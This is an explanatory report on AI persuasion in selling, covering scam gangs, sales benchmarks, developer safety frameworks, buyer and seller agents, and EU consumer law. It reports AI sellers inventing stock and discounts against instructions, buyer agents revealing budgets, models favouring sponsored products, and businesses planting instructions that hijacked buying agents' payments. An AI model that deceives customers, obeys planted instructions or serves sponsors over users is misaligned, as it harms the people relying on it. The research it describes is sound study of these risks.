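The same researchers compared AI with human operators directly. In their study, 22 people completed a week of text conversations with two partners each, supposedly for research on how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that pretended to be a person. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

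The AI persuaded 46% of participants (roughly ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (roughly four). If the two were equally persuasive, a gap at least this large would occur between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many participants installed both apps. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have wanted more regardless of who recommended it.

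The evidence on trust is a little stronger. Participants trusted the AI more overall, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and less certain in perceived reliability. One participant called the AI partner "a very good listener".

The human partners were people from the lead author's university with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues think that experienced criminals would have done better. They also did this as part of their normal jobs. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so it had far more conversation in which to win them over. Similarly, in the contests with debaters, AI gained much of its lead by saying more in the same time. Constant availability is a real advantage for a seller, but it is separate from skill in choosing what to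 say.

Installing a free app is also very different from handing over savings, and the gangs treat the two differently. In one operation the researchers examined, about 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. Once a victim trusted them, they had to pass the victim to a small group of senior people, who asked for the money.

Insiders had not seen AI take over the trust-building stage completely, mainly, they said, because forced labour was still cheaper. That reason should weaken as AI prices fall. Cost matters less in the final stage, which is short and very profitable. Insiders considered that stage too important to automate because it requires improvisation and a careful reading of the victim's emotions. Their organisation may be slow to change, and most of their views predate the models that beat champion debaters. But the gangs had a strong incentive to use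 whatever made the most money, and as of 2025 they were using their best people for the final stage.

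## Tests of selling skill and the search for a best-human baseline

The gangs kept their best people for the moment when the victim had to hand over money. An AI would have to beat people like these to outsell the best humans, but a trial with top sellers and real customers is slow and expensive. Several teams have therefore tested AI on simulated customers, which are language models that play the buyer. A simulated customer costs very little, doesn't tire and can raise the same doubts with every seller. The results are useful only if it reacts to sellers roughly as a real customer would.

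### How SalesLLM works

*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SalesLLM, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) with 1,000 sales scenarios in Chinese and 805 in English. Each scenario pairs a product, such as a savings account or a vacuum cleaner, with a customer who has an age, a job, some worries and a set level of resistance. The AI seller receives a product sheet and has up to 20 rounds of conversation to make the sale.

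General chatbots make poor customers because their training has taught them to be wordy and helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, it slipped into the seller's role in 17% of its turns. The researchers therefore trained a small model, CustomerLM, on more than 8,000 sales conversations, which cut the rate to 9%. They set each customer's resistance by writing an inclination to buy into its instructions:

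| Level | Inclination to buy | Customer's character | Average score of six AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | Motivated and quick to decide | 6.79 |
| Medium | 0.50 | Has concerns that good evidence can settle | 6.22 |
| Hard | 0.20 | Sceptical and sensitive to price | 5.45 |
| Very hard | 0.10 | Wants detailed proof and usually postpones | 5.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | Looks for reasons to reject the seller | 4.98 |

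The score combines the outcome with the quality of the selling:

score = 0.5 × buying intent + 0.5 × selling performance

A program trained on 19,178 labelled marketing conversations scores buying intent by sorting the customer's final attitude into five classes. Clear intent to buy earns 10 points, potential interest 8, no intention 6, minimal replies 4 and insults 2. A language model scores selling performance, giving up to 10 points for finding out needs, resolving objections, winning a commitment and agreeing a next step. It is told to credit only progress that appears in the customer's own words.

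In one scenario, the model DeepSeek-Chat sold running shoes to someone training for a marathon. It asked how far he ran and on what ground, recommended a shoe and offered to place the order, and he agreed. The total score of 8.5 was the average of the scores for the buyer's intent and the selling performance. His clear intent to buy earned 10, so the selling performance must have earned 7. In the same scenario, GPT-4o kept asking questions and offering lists, and scored 4.2.

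A seller who gets a polite refusal and makes no substantial progress still scores at least 4, so the scores are not conversion rates. A score of 6.6 instead of 6.0 does not mean that a model sells 10% more.

The shoe sale also shows how the test can reward bad selling. DeepSeek-Chat said the shop had the customer's size in stock, although he hadn't mentioned a size. Su and colleagues call such inventions "beneficial hallucinations" because they help to close the deal. It was also a trail shoe, and the customer ran mostly on roads. A real buyer might have sent it back after running in it, but the simulated customer never used it. The researchers also found that AI sellers sometimes made up discounts, against their instructions.

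### A human score, and two customers who disagree

Su and colleagues also had human salespeople sell in Chinese to a customer played by GPT-4o. The salespeople scored 6.33. Five of the 15 AI models scored higher, led by DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6 with 6.74 each. The salespeople had at least a year's experience in finance or consumer products. The researchers describe them as junior to intermediate and stress that matching this group does not mean matching experts.

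Even that modest conclusion depends on which model plays the customer. When CustomerLM played the Chinese customer, the small model GLM-4-9B ranked first, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 6.52 to 5.93. Su and colleagues consider CustomerLM the more realistic customer and the harder to persuade, but they report no human score against it.

In English, the models' scores with the two simulated customers had a correlation of only 0.24, so a model's score with one customer predicts about 6% of the variation in scores with the other. The correlation is uncertain because there were only 15 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7. But chance variation in individual scores is probably too small to explain the disagreement. When Tannenbaum ran the sales chatbot Javo on the same 805 English scenarios, the interval around its score was only 0.14 points either way, while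 switching the customer from GPT-4o to CustomerLM lowered Gemma-3-27B's score by 0.88 points and raised that of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2 by 0.23. The two customers seem to respond to different things, so at least one must be a poor guide to real buyers.

One clear strength of CustomerLM is that it can simulate a customer who loses patience. In one scenario, the customer had said she would think about buying a fitness tracker. The AI seller responded with a limited-time discount, a story about other happy customers and a warning about low stock, and she told it to stop messaging her. GPT-4o tends to stay polite under this sort of pressure, so a test that uses it as the customer would not show how pushiness can drive customers away.

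Other evidence casts doubt on how well either customer follows its instructions. Customers who ended up clearly wanting to buy had instructions giving them an average inclination to buy of 0.33, compared with 0.31 for the rest. If customers had bought as often as their assigned inclinations implied, the averages would have been roughly 0.6 and 0.2. Su and colleagues take the small difference as reassurance that the score doesn't simply repeat the inclination they assigned. Resistance lowered the overall score, as the table shows, but had almost no connection with whether the seller closed the deal. Real customers who are set against buying should be much harder to close.

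In the benchmark's main validation, eight people with sales backgrounds rated 2,000 of the conversations, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the automatic scores. This is good evidence that the scores match what people think of a transcript, but it provides little evidence about whether a higher-scoring model would sell more to real customers.

### Resistant buyers in SmartSalesBench

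*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) is a test of selling Samsung phones in India. The five researchers work at a Samsung research institute. They created 12 buyer characters, each with a budget, a core fear and a type of argument that might win them over. One is loyal to Apple, another worries about surveillance, and a third is an older man who fears that the phone will be too complicated. Five seller characters, from a call-centre worker to a store manager, try to sell them one of 15 phone models. The benchmark contains 13,680 conversations.

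Teja and colleagues tested four small open models, each of which wrote both the seller's and the buyer's lines. In the basic version, Llama 3.1 8B made a sale in 24% of conversations and Phi-3.5-mini in 73%. They treat Phi's high rate as a sign that its buyers gave in too easily, and chose Llama for their main experiments. This is sensible, but the conversion rates can't be used to rank the models as sellers, because each model sold to a buyer it had written itself. SalesLLM is better designed in this respect because every seller faces the same customer.

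Comparisons within one model are more informative. Cutting conversations from ten turns to five reduced Llama's conversion rate from 24% to 10%. Allowing twenty turns left it at about 23%, so persisting beyond ten turns gained nothing, at least with these buyers. Bringing in a store manager who could offer a bigger discount raised the rate only to 25%.

The buyers may not be very realistic, though. The Apple loyalist was among the easiest to sell a Samsung phone, which would be surprising in a real Apple loyalist. Some sellers persuaded her about half the time, while the business owner bought in roughly a fifth of conversations or fewer. The benchmark also has no human sellers, so it can't show how AI compares with people.

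### Experienced sellers on the same test

Tannenbaum added more experienced human sellers to SalesLLM. He recruited 12 with one to three years of experience and 12 with at least five, and paid them $32 an hour plus $8 for each deal they closed. They sold in English to CustomerLM on a subset of 200 scenarios.

| Seller | Score |
|---|---|
| Javo, the sales chatbot from Tannenbaum's company | 7.01 |
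| People with five or more years' experience | 6.88 |
| Best frontier model | 6.21 |
| People with one to three years' experience | 6.13 |
| Javo's underlying model before sales training | 5.73 |

On these figures, the best general-purpose model sells about as well as a fairly new salesperson and clearly worse than an experienced one. Javo's lead over the experienced group is too small to be conclusive, since the bottom of its confidence interval is 6.87, even before allowing for uncertainty in the human score. Twelve people recruited through referrals and a freelancing website can't represent the world's best salespeople. Five years in a job doesn't guarantee skill, since some people with twenty years of experience are mediocre.

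Tannenbaum's own field trial gives a reason to distrust the benchmark. In the simulation, Javo beat the less experienced sellers by 0.88 points, more than the gap between the two human groups. On live websites, it only tied with chat staff who typically had about two years in the job. Real customers knew that Javo was an AI, which may have reduced its advantage. Javo's training may also have made it better at pleasing simulated customers than real ones.

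A version of Javo without the training to follow shop policy scored slightly higher, at 7.13. The difference could be chance, but like the invented discounts, it suggests that this kind of test doesn't penalize sellers for breaking shop rules.

### How the answer depends on the tail

Comparing AI with an experienced group still doesn't identify the best human. The contests with expert persuaders provide the most detailed evidence on individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individuals were, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while AI averaged 13.9.

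This result is less decisive than it seems. People averaged only about 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, so luck had a large effect on individual results. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, the researchers used a method that pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average. The method is sound, but it would also make an exceptionally skilled persuader look closer to average.

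Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues note that chance alone would produce about 16 such results, but that figure assumes every person was truly as good as AI. Most were clearly worse, so chance should produce far fewer than 16, which makes the three results harder to dismiss. The results could still be due to chance, and the obvious next step would be to test those three people again.

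The researchers also fitted a bell curve to each group. From the curve for laypeople selected through a tournament, they estimated that a new member would have a 0.09% chance, or about one in 1,100, of being more persuasive than AI. These laypeople were already roughly the top tenth of entrants, so the figure for the general public would be about one in 11,000, or around 4,500 people in a country with 50 million adults.

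The score of "the best human" therefore depends on how many people are compared. The selected laypeople averaged 7.2 points, and the one-in-1,100 figure implies a standard deviation of about 2.1. With that average and spread, the best of 50 such people would be expected to score about 12 points, the best of 1,000 about 14, and the best of a million nearly 18. AI would beat the best seller on a typical sales team, roughly tie with the best of a thousand people, and clearly lose to the best of a million.

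All of this rests on the far end of a curve, known as its tail, where there are no observations. Among 87 selected laypeople, the curve predicts less than a tenth of a person above AI. Modest changes in its shape make an enormous difference:

| Assumed distribution of skill among selected laypeople | Chance of beating AI |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.5 points | 1 in 250,000 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 2.1 points | 1 in 1,100 |
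| Heavier-tailed curve, standard deviation 2.1 points | 1 in 200 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 points | 1 in 80 |

(The heavier-tailed curve is a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has more extreme values than a bell curve with the same standard deviation.)

We can't tell from the data which row is right. For the elite debaters, the best estimate of the spread in skill was zero, so Hackenburg and colleagues instead used the average across the groups, 0.7 points. With a spread that small, any debater who has ever lived would be very unlikely to beat the AI. But the experiment may have hidden real differences between people, because it limited everyone to short typed conversations with strangers.

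Some salespeople bring in many times what their colleagues do, but revenue can have this heavy tail even when differences in skill per conversation are fairly ordinary. Revenue depends on reach, engagement, conversion rate and order size. Someone who is 50% above average on all four brings in about five times the average revenue (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), and good territories and referrals from old customers widen the gap further. The most useful sales records would come from call centres that route customers to sellers at random, where differences in conversion rate mostly reflect skill and luck.

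### A test against top sellers

A sound comparison would start with such records. Once researchers had found sellers who stayed ahead from one period to the next, they would randomly assign new customers to these sellers or to the AI, under the following conditions:

- Customers spend their own money on products that cost enough to make them think.
- Both sides get the same kinds of leads, product information, permitted discounts and time per customer.
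- Some conversations take place by telephone and others by text, since AI's advantage in text comes largely from writing faster than people can.
- Both sides follow the same rules on honesty and pressure, and auditors who don't know the purpose of the study check the transcripts.
- The main result counts everyone assigned to each side, including people who hang up.
- Researchers subtract returns and cancellations, and ask buyers some months later whether they would make the same choice again.

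The last condition could reverse the result. Suppose the AI sells to 11% of customers and the top sellers to 10%, but 15% of the AI's buyers return the product, compared with 5% of the top sellers' buyers. After returns, the AI has sold to 9.35% of customers and the top sellers to 9.5%.

Tannenbaum's trial met some of these conditions, since it deducted refunds from revenue and had auditors check conversations. The auditors reviewed 1,000 conversations by human staff, but the published table compares only the two AI sellers on unsupported claims and pressure tactics. It therefore doesn't show whether Javo or the human staff were more honest.

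The test would need many customers. Suppose the true conversion rates are 11% and 10%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. The number of customers needed on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.11 − 0.10)²

n = 7.84 × 0.1879 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 14,700

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called power. The second bracket measures how much individual outcomes vary, and the last term is the square of the difference to be detected. Because the difference is squared, detecting a two-point lead (12% against 10%) would require only about 3,800 customers on each side. Testing AI and people by both telephone and text would take four groups of 14,700, or about 59,000 customers. A large company could run a test of this size, since one of the online retailer's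 chatbot experiments covered nearly 45,000.

The calculation treats the sellers as fixed. If 20 top sellers take part and their true conversion rates have a standard deviation of two points, a different 20 would give a noticeably different average. That extra uncertainty cuts the chance of detecting a one-point lead from 80% to about 40% if the conclusion is about top sellers in general. Adding sellers would help more than giving the same 20 more customers.

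### What AI developers measure

Developers have their own reasons to test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. In late 2023, OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing the most dangerous AI abilities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI initially tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, each graded from low to critical.

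The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion. The framework now tracks abilities in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and names five more for further research, and persuasion is in neither group. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

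Superhuman selling would probably fail this test even if it harmed many buyers. The contests with debaters show that persuasion is measurable, but losses from bad purchases build up slowly, and refunds can reverse many of them. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. This division of labour would be defensible if regulators had good tests of their own.

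A related risk has since returned to OpenAI's policies under a new name, "harmful manipulation". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union and serves as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Its definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which could in principle include selling, but the examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

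The document sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. The argument is somewhat convincing for selling, because harm depends heavily on what a company tells the model to sell and how. The disagreement between simulated customers also shows how misleading a cheap test before release could be. However, monitoring can miss harm that appears only in the outcome, because a sales conversation can look harmless even when the customer buys something she will regret.

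In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. Because the level concerns severe harm on a large scale, a model could outsell every human in an ordinary shop without reaching it.

OpenAI already uses a best-human baseline for loss of control, where its top tier describes a model that is "superior to the most expert humans" at most complex projects. A similar tier for manipulation would require measuring how persuasive the most expert humans are, with enough people and conversations to estimate the top of the range reliably.

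## Who gains when selling skill can be bought

A company that buys an AI seller needs to outsell its rivals, and it can do that even if the AI is no better than the best human salesperson. But its rivals can often buy the same system.

### A contest over a fixed market

Economists describe this sort of rivalry with contest functions, formulas that convert each side's effort into a chance of winning or a share of a prize. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, mention an application to advertising from 1958. A simple version for two sellers is:

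seller A's share = aX ÷ (aX + bY)

X and Y are the amounts that A and B spend on selling, and a and b measure how effective each pound is. If both spend the same and are equally effective, each gets half the market. If A buys an AI that makes its spending three times as effective, its share rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%. If B then buys the same AI, each gets half the market again.

Sellers also choose how much to spend. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a formula for the point at which neither side can gain by changing its spending. Two equal rivals each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth. Suppose the market is worth £1 million in profit before selling costs. Extending the calculation to unequal rivals gives these results, before the price of the AI:

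| Who has the AI | Each seller spends | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £250,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| Only A | £187,500 | £562,500 | £62,500 |
| Both | £250,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 |

B loses most of its profit unless it buys the AI too. Once both have it, each earns what it did before, minus what it paid for the AI. A supplier with no competitors could charge each seller up to £187,500, the amount a seller would lose by going without. It could earn more by selling to only one, because each would bid up to £500,000 to be the one with the AI. Competition between AI companies should keep actual prices far below these amounts.

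The formula can be misleading because it uses effectiveness per pound. The sales chatbot Javo roughly matched human staff at about 2% of the cost per conversation, so it would count as more than 50 times as effective per pound. But a shop can't hold 50 times as many conversations unless it attracts enough visitors.

Market shares may also be more or less sensitive to effort than the formula implies. Jia and colleagues describe versions of the formula that raise each side's effort to a power. With a power of one half, which might suit customers who mostly buy from habit, a threefold advantage in effort gives A only 63% of the market. With a power of three, it gives A 96%.

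### When selling adds customers or information

The simple formula assumes that one of the sellers always gets the customer. Jia and colleagues also describe a version in which neither may win:

seller A's share = aX ÷ (s + aX + bY)

If s equals the two sellers' combined effort, half of the potential customers buy something. If both sellers then become three times as effective, that share rises to 75%. Both sellers make more sales, although the split between them stays the same.

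The evidence on whether AI enlarges a market is mixed. An online retailer sold more with a chatbot than with no service, though some of the extra customers might otherwise have bought elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot could steer readers towards sponsored books, but did not find that it sold more books in total.

Corchón separates contests that produce nothing of value, such as a fight over a monopoly, from those that produce something useful, such as research. A planner acting for the good of society would stop many of the useless ones and might subsidise the useful ones. Selling can be either kind of contest. When two shops use AI to answer questions about laptops accurately, customers get more suitable laptops, even if each shop keeps half the market. But if both shops use it to invent deadlines for buying, customers are worse off and neither shop gains on the other.

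### Two routes to concentration

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Influence could go to those who can afford the best systems, such as large companies, political campaigns and states. It could also go to the companies that supply the systems, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

A richer firm can keep its advantage even when its competitors have the same AI. If a large firm spends nine times as much as a small one and is equally effective, it gets 90% of the market. If only the large firm has an AI that triples its effectiveness, its share rises to 96%. If both firms have the AI, the large firm still gets 90%. If only the small firm has it, the large firm's share falls to 75%.

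The most expensive AI may not be much more persuasive than a cheap one. In the *Science* experiments on political persuasion, a small model with help choosing its replies matched a version of GPT-4o. If the same is true of selling, large firms' advantage will still come mostly from reaching more people.

Suppliers of AI sellers can have power even when all shops have equal access to the AI. Suppose every electronics shop rents its AI seller from a company that also makes phones, and the AI won't recommend that customers switch to another brand. No shop could overcome this by spending more on the same system. A shop could switch to another supplier or run a model that anyone can download, so this kind of power requires either very few suppliers or suppliers with similar policies.

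### The case for cheap persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how AI could spread influence more widely, with cheap persuasion helping small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. For example, AI would let a charity that can't afford even one professional canvasser start having fundraising conversations. The formula's result that giving everyone the same AI leaves shares unchanged doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the small side was already competing.

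AI persuasion could also leave people better informed, because it works largely by supplying information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The benefit depends on what the AI replaces. Much human advocacy is selective or misleading, so even an imperfect AI could be an improvement.

Competition alone may not make AI sellers accurate, though. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a seller would have gained little within a single conversation by being honest. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the AI than on its audience.

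### Agents that bargain for buyers

Buyers can use AI too. An AI agent can search, negotiate and pay on someone's behalf, and a customer with a good one might not need to resist a skilled seller herself.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with a baseline of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, a weaker model got about 9.5% less when selling the same products and paid about 2% more when buying them. If a product costs the seller £80 and normally sells for £100, a 9.5% lower price removes nearly half the profit.

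The seller's choice of model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by 2.6 percentage points when the seller used GPT-3.5, a weak model, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when the buyer used GPT-3.5. These results suggest that merchants have more to gain from a better agent than customers do, though part of the difference may be because only the seller knew the cost.

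Many buyers' agents revealed their customers' budgets, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and some then paid more than the retail price. The stronger models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did not overpay in this way.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining over real belongings. Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The company ran four versions of the market, one of which determined the actual exchange of goods. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20.

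The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

A couple of dollars is easy to miss on second-hand goods, and people might check the price of a car more carefully. But the participants could compare their results from all four markets, whereas a real customer would see only one deal. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to prices, so customers may not be able to make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain harder. Anthropic sells the stronger model and chose its own staff as participants, so it would be useful for others to repeat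 the experiment.

Simulated deals with newer models show a larger gap. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini earned $680, or 27% less.

A model's general ability doesn't always predict how well it bargains. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that the very small GPT-4.1-nano often captured the entire available gain when selling a house. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the agent with better information got the smaller share of the gains with all five models tested, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. The informed agents may have revealed too much of what they knew. If so, merchants have a reason to train their own agents to reveal less.

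Bargaining agents can also increase the total gains from trade. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that, in its multi-party negotiations, trades AI helped to propose produced larger joint gains than trades people proposed alone. When AI could negotiate on people's behalf, even participants who didn't use it benefited.

### How sellers can influence a buyer's agent

An agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, but it has weaknesses that few human shoppers share. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Some customers' agents came close to the best possible result when the three best matches were already picked out for them.

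Bansal and colleagues then let businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about rivals, and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

All the models also chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. This gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a seller could gain more by replying quickly than by improving its product. Newer models may do this less, but sellers will probably keep looking for similar weaknesses.

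*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures this kind of influence in money by varying a product's price until the agent no longer prefers it. If an agent is equally likely to choose a £20 kettle with a "best seller" badge and an identical £17 kettle without one, the badge is worth £3 to the merchant.

### Advisers that sellers pay

An AI assistant that sellers can't fool may still serve their interests. According to Quartz, Microsoft's Copilot has had sponsored content from the beginning, and Google has tested advertisements in its AI Mode search results. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that publishers could share advertising revenue with assistants that show their advertisements. Even companies with no advertisers of their own would then have a reason to make their assistants favour some sellers.

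In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington tested models with instructions that only suggested favouring certain airlines. The models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight between 28% (Claude 4.5 Opus) and 83% (Grok 4.1 Fast) of the time. On average, they recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

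Users have an easy defence, at least for now. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the best of four short user requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But this helps only people who know to ask, and a company could probably train its assistant to favour sponsors anyway.

Asking an assistant for a fair comparison also fails if its earlier questions were biased. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shop to show that an assistant can favour a sponsor through its questions, even if its final ranking ignores sponsorship. For example, if the sponsor's laptop has the longest battery life, an assistant that asks a customer only about battery life will recommend that laptop, although she may care more about weight.

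### Why one system can't be both adviser and seller

Tannenbaum distinguishes an adviser loyal to the buyer from a seller loyal to the merchant. The adviser helps the buyer compare options, admits uncertainty, and recommends buying nothing if nothing suits her. The seller finds out whether she is likely to buy, answers her objections, and proposes a next step. Both roles are legitimate, and both lead to the same recommendation when the merchant's product is the best one for her.

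A buyer's interests conflict with the shop's when the product is wrong for her or the price is negotiable. Suppose she would pay up to £600 for a laptop and the shop would accept £450. Her adviser should keep the £600 secret and aim for £450, while the shop's seller should keep the £450 secret and aim for £600. A system that served both would know both limits and would have to decide how to divide the £150 between them. It could follow a published rule, but then it would be acting as a mediator and nobody would be bargaining for her.

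Good behaviour in testing doesn't remove this conflict. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that a developer can correct a biased model and still have the same commercial interest in every later decision. Disclosing the interest may not be enough either. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), models sometimes disclosed that a decision would affect an executive's bonus, then used the bonus as a business reason for their recommendation.

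Buyers could avoid sponsored advice by paying for their own agents, and 46% of the participants in Project Deal said they would pay for one like theirs. But the quality of a buyer's agent would then depend on what the buyer could afford, and most of the bargaining experiments suggest that buyers with weaker agents would pay more for the same goods.

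## Consumer protection law and persuasive AI sellers

Consumer law still protects buyers who can't afford a good agent. Most of that law predates AI sellers, and it deals better with lies, hidden fees and harassment than with an AI that sells without them.

Suppose a customer called Anna has talked several times to a sports shop's chatbot, which the shop clearly labels as an AI. In the spring she told it that her doctor was worried about her blood pressure and that she never had time for the gym. The shop's records show that she usually shops late in the evening. One Thursday at 11.20 p.m. she asks about running socks. The chatbot answers, then adds that regular exercise tends to lower blood pressure, that a €1,200 exercise bike would fold away beside her bed, and that the bike's sale price ends on Sunday.

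All of this is true. The software chose those facts and that moment because similar customers had bought the bike in similar conditions. It did not mention that half of buyers stop riding the bike within two months, which the shop knows from the bike's app. Anna buys the bike, stops riding it after five weeks and regrets the purchase.

These are the main laws that might help her:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty |
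|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | In cross-border cases, countries must allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | Applies since February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) | Applies since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the European Commission handles |
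| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Usually no fine for a first breach |
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | In force | $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the breach is deliberate |
| California's bot disclosure law | In force since 2019 | $2,500 a violation, under the state's unfair competition law |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Consumer rules in force since April 2025 | 10% of worldwide turnover |

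### False impressions and pressure in EU law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices, aggressive practices, and practices that fall short of "professional diligence", roughly the care and good faith that people can expect from an honest trader. Each ban requires showing that the practice was likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken.

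Under the directive, a true statement can still be misleading if the overall presentation is likely to deceive people, or if the seller leaves out something the average consumer needs to know. Anna's best argument is that the shop didn't tell buyers how many people give up. But the information the directive treats as essential in an offer mostly concerns the product and the deal, such as main features and price. A court would probably hesitate to create a rule that also required every gym and piano teacher to tell new customers how many people quit.

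The sale to Anna would probably be hard to challenge as aggressive. Under the directive, an aggressive practice has to involve harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence means using a position of power to put pressure on someone. In deciding whether a practice meets this test, courts must consider the seller's timing and persistence, and whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the buyer's judgement. Anna started the conversation, received one suggestion and could have closed the window.

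Slightly different facts would change the result. She would have a serious claim if the chatbot had brought up her blood pressure every night for two weeks, or had used a recent death in her family to sell her the bike.

### The average consumer and the individual buyer

EU law describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This standard works well for a poster or a television advertisement, which everybody sees in the same form, but badly for a seller that writes something different for each person.

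Suppose an AI has 1,000 sales pitches, and each one persuades a different 0.1% of customers to buy and has no effect on anyone else. If the AI always picks the right pitch for each customer, it will persuade all of them. But a regulator that tested the pitches one at a time on the average consumer would approve every one, because each would seem harmless.

The directive partly allows for this. If a seller targets a group, its practices are judged by their effect on the average member of that group. Under the Commission's non-binding 2021 guidance, that group could be one person if the selling is highly personalised. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the average consumer need not be perfectly rational and that cognitive biases can impair their decisions. But the court did not treat exploiting a bias as automatically unfair.

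Even with the right standard, Anna would have trouble proving that the pitch caused her purchase. Suppose the shop's randomised test shows that 8% of customers like her buy the bike after a tailored, well-timed pitch, and 5% do after seeing a plain description. If the pitch put nobody off, three of every eight buyers who received it bought because of it. The chance that Anna was one of those three is 37.5%, so she would lose in a court that requires causation to be more likely than not, and so would each of the other seven. A regulator would have an easier case because it only has to show that the practice was likely to change decisions. The shop's test is strong evidence of that, if the regulator can get it.

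The law could avoid this problem by judging what the seller did instead of how a typical buyer would react. The DSA Observatory (2026) wants EU law to treat exploiting "digital asymmetry" or "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence in itself. Digital asymmetry is, roughly, the gap between what a company knows and controls online and what its customers do. This approach would suit Anna's case much better. But every shop knows more than its customers about what sells, so the law would need to define when using that knowledge becomes exploitation.

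The average-consumer standard also helps honest sellers, because they can check a message against it before sending it. No shop can predict every customer's private weaknesses, but that defence is less convincing when the shop's software has recorded a customer's weakness and used it to choose the message.

### The AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act

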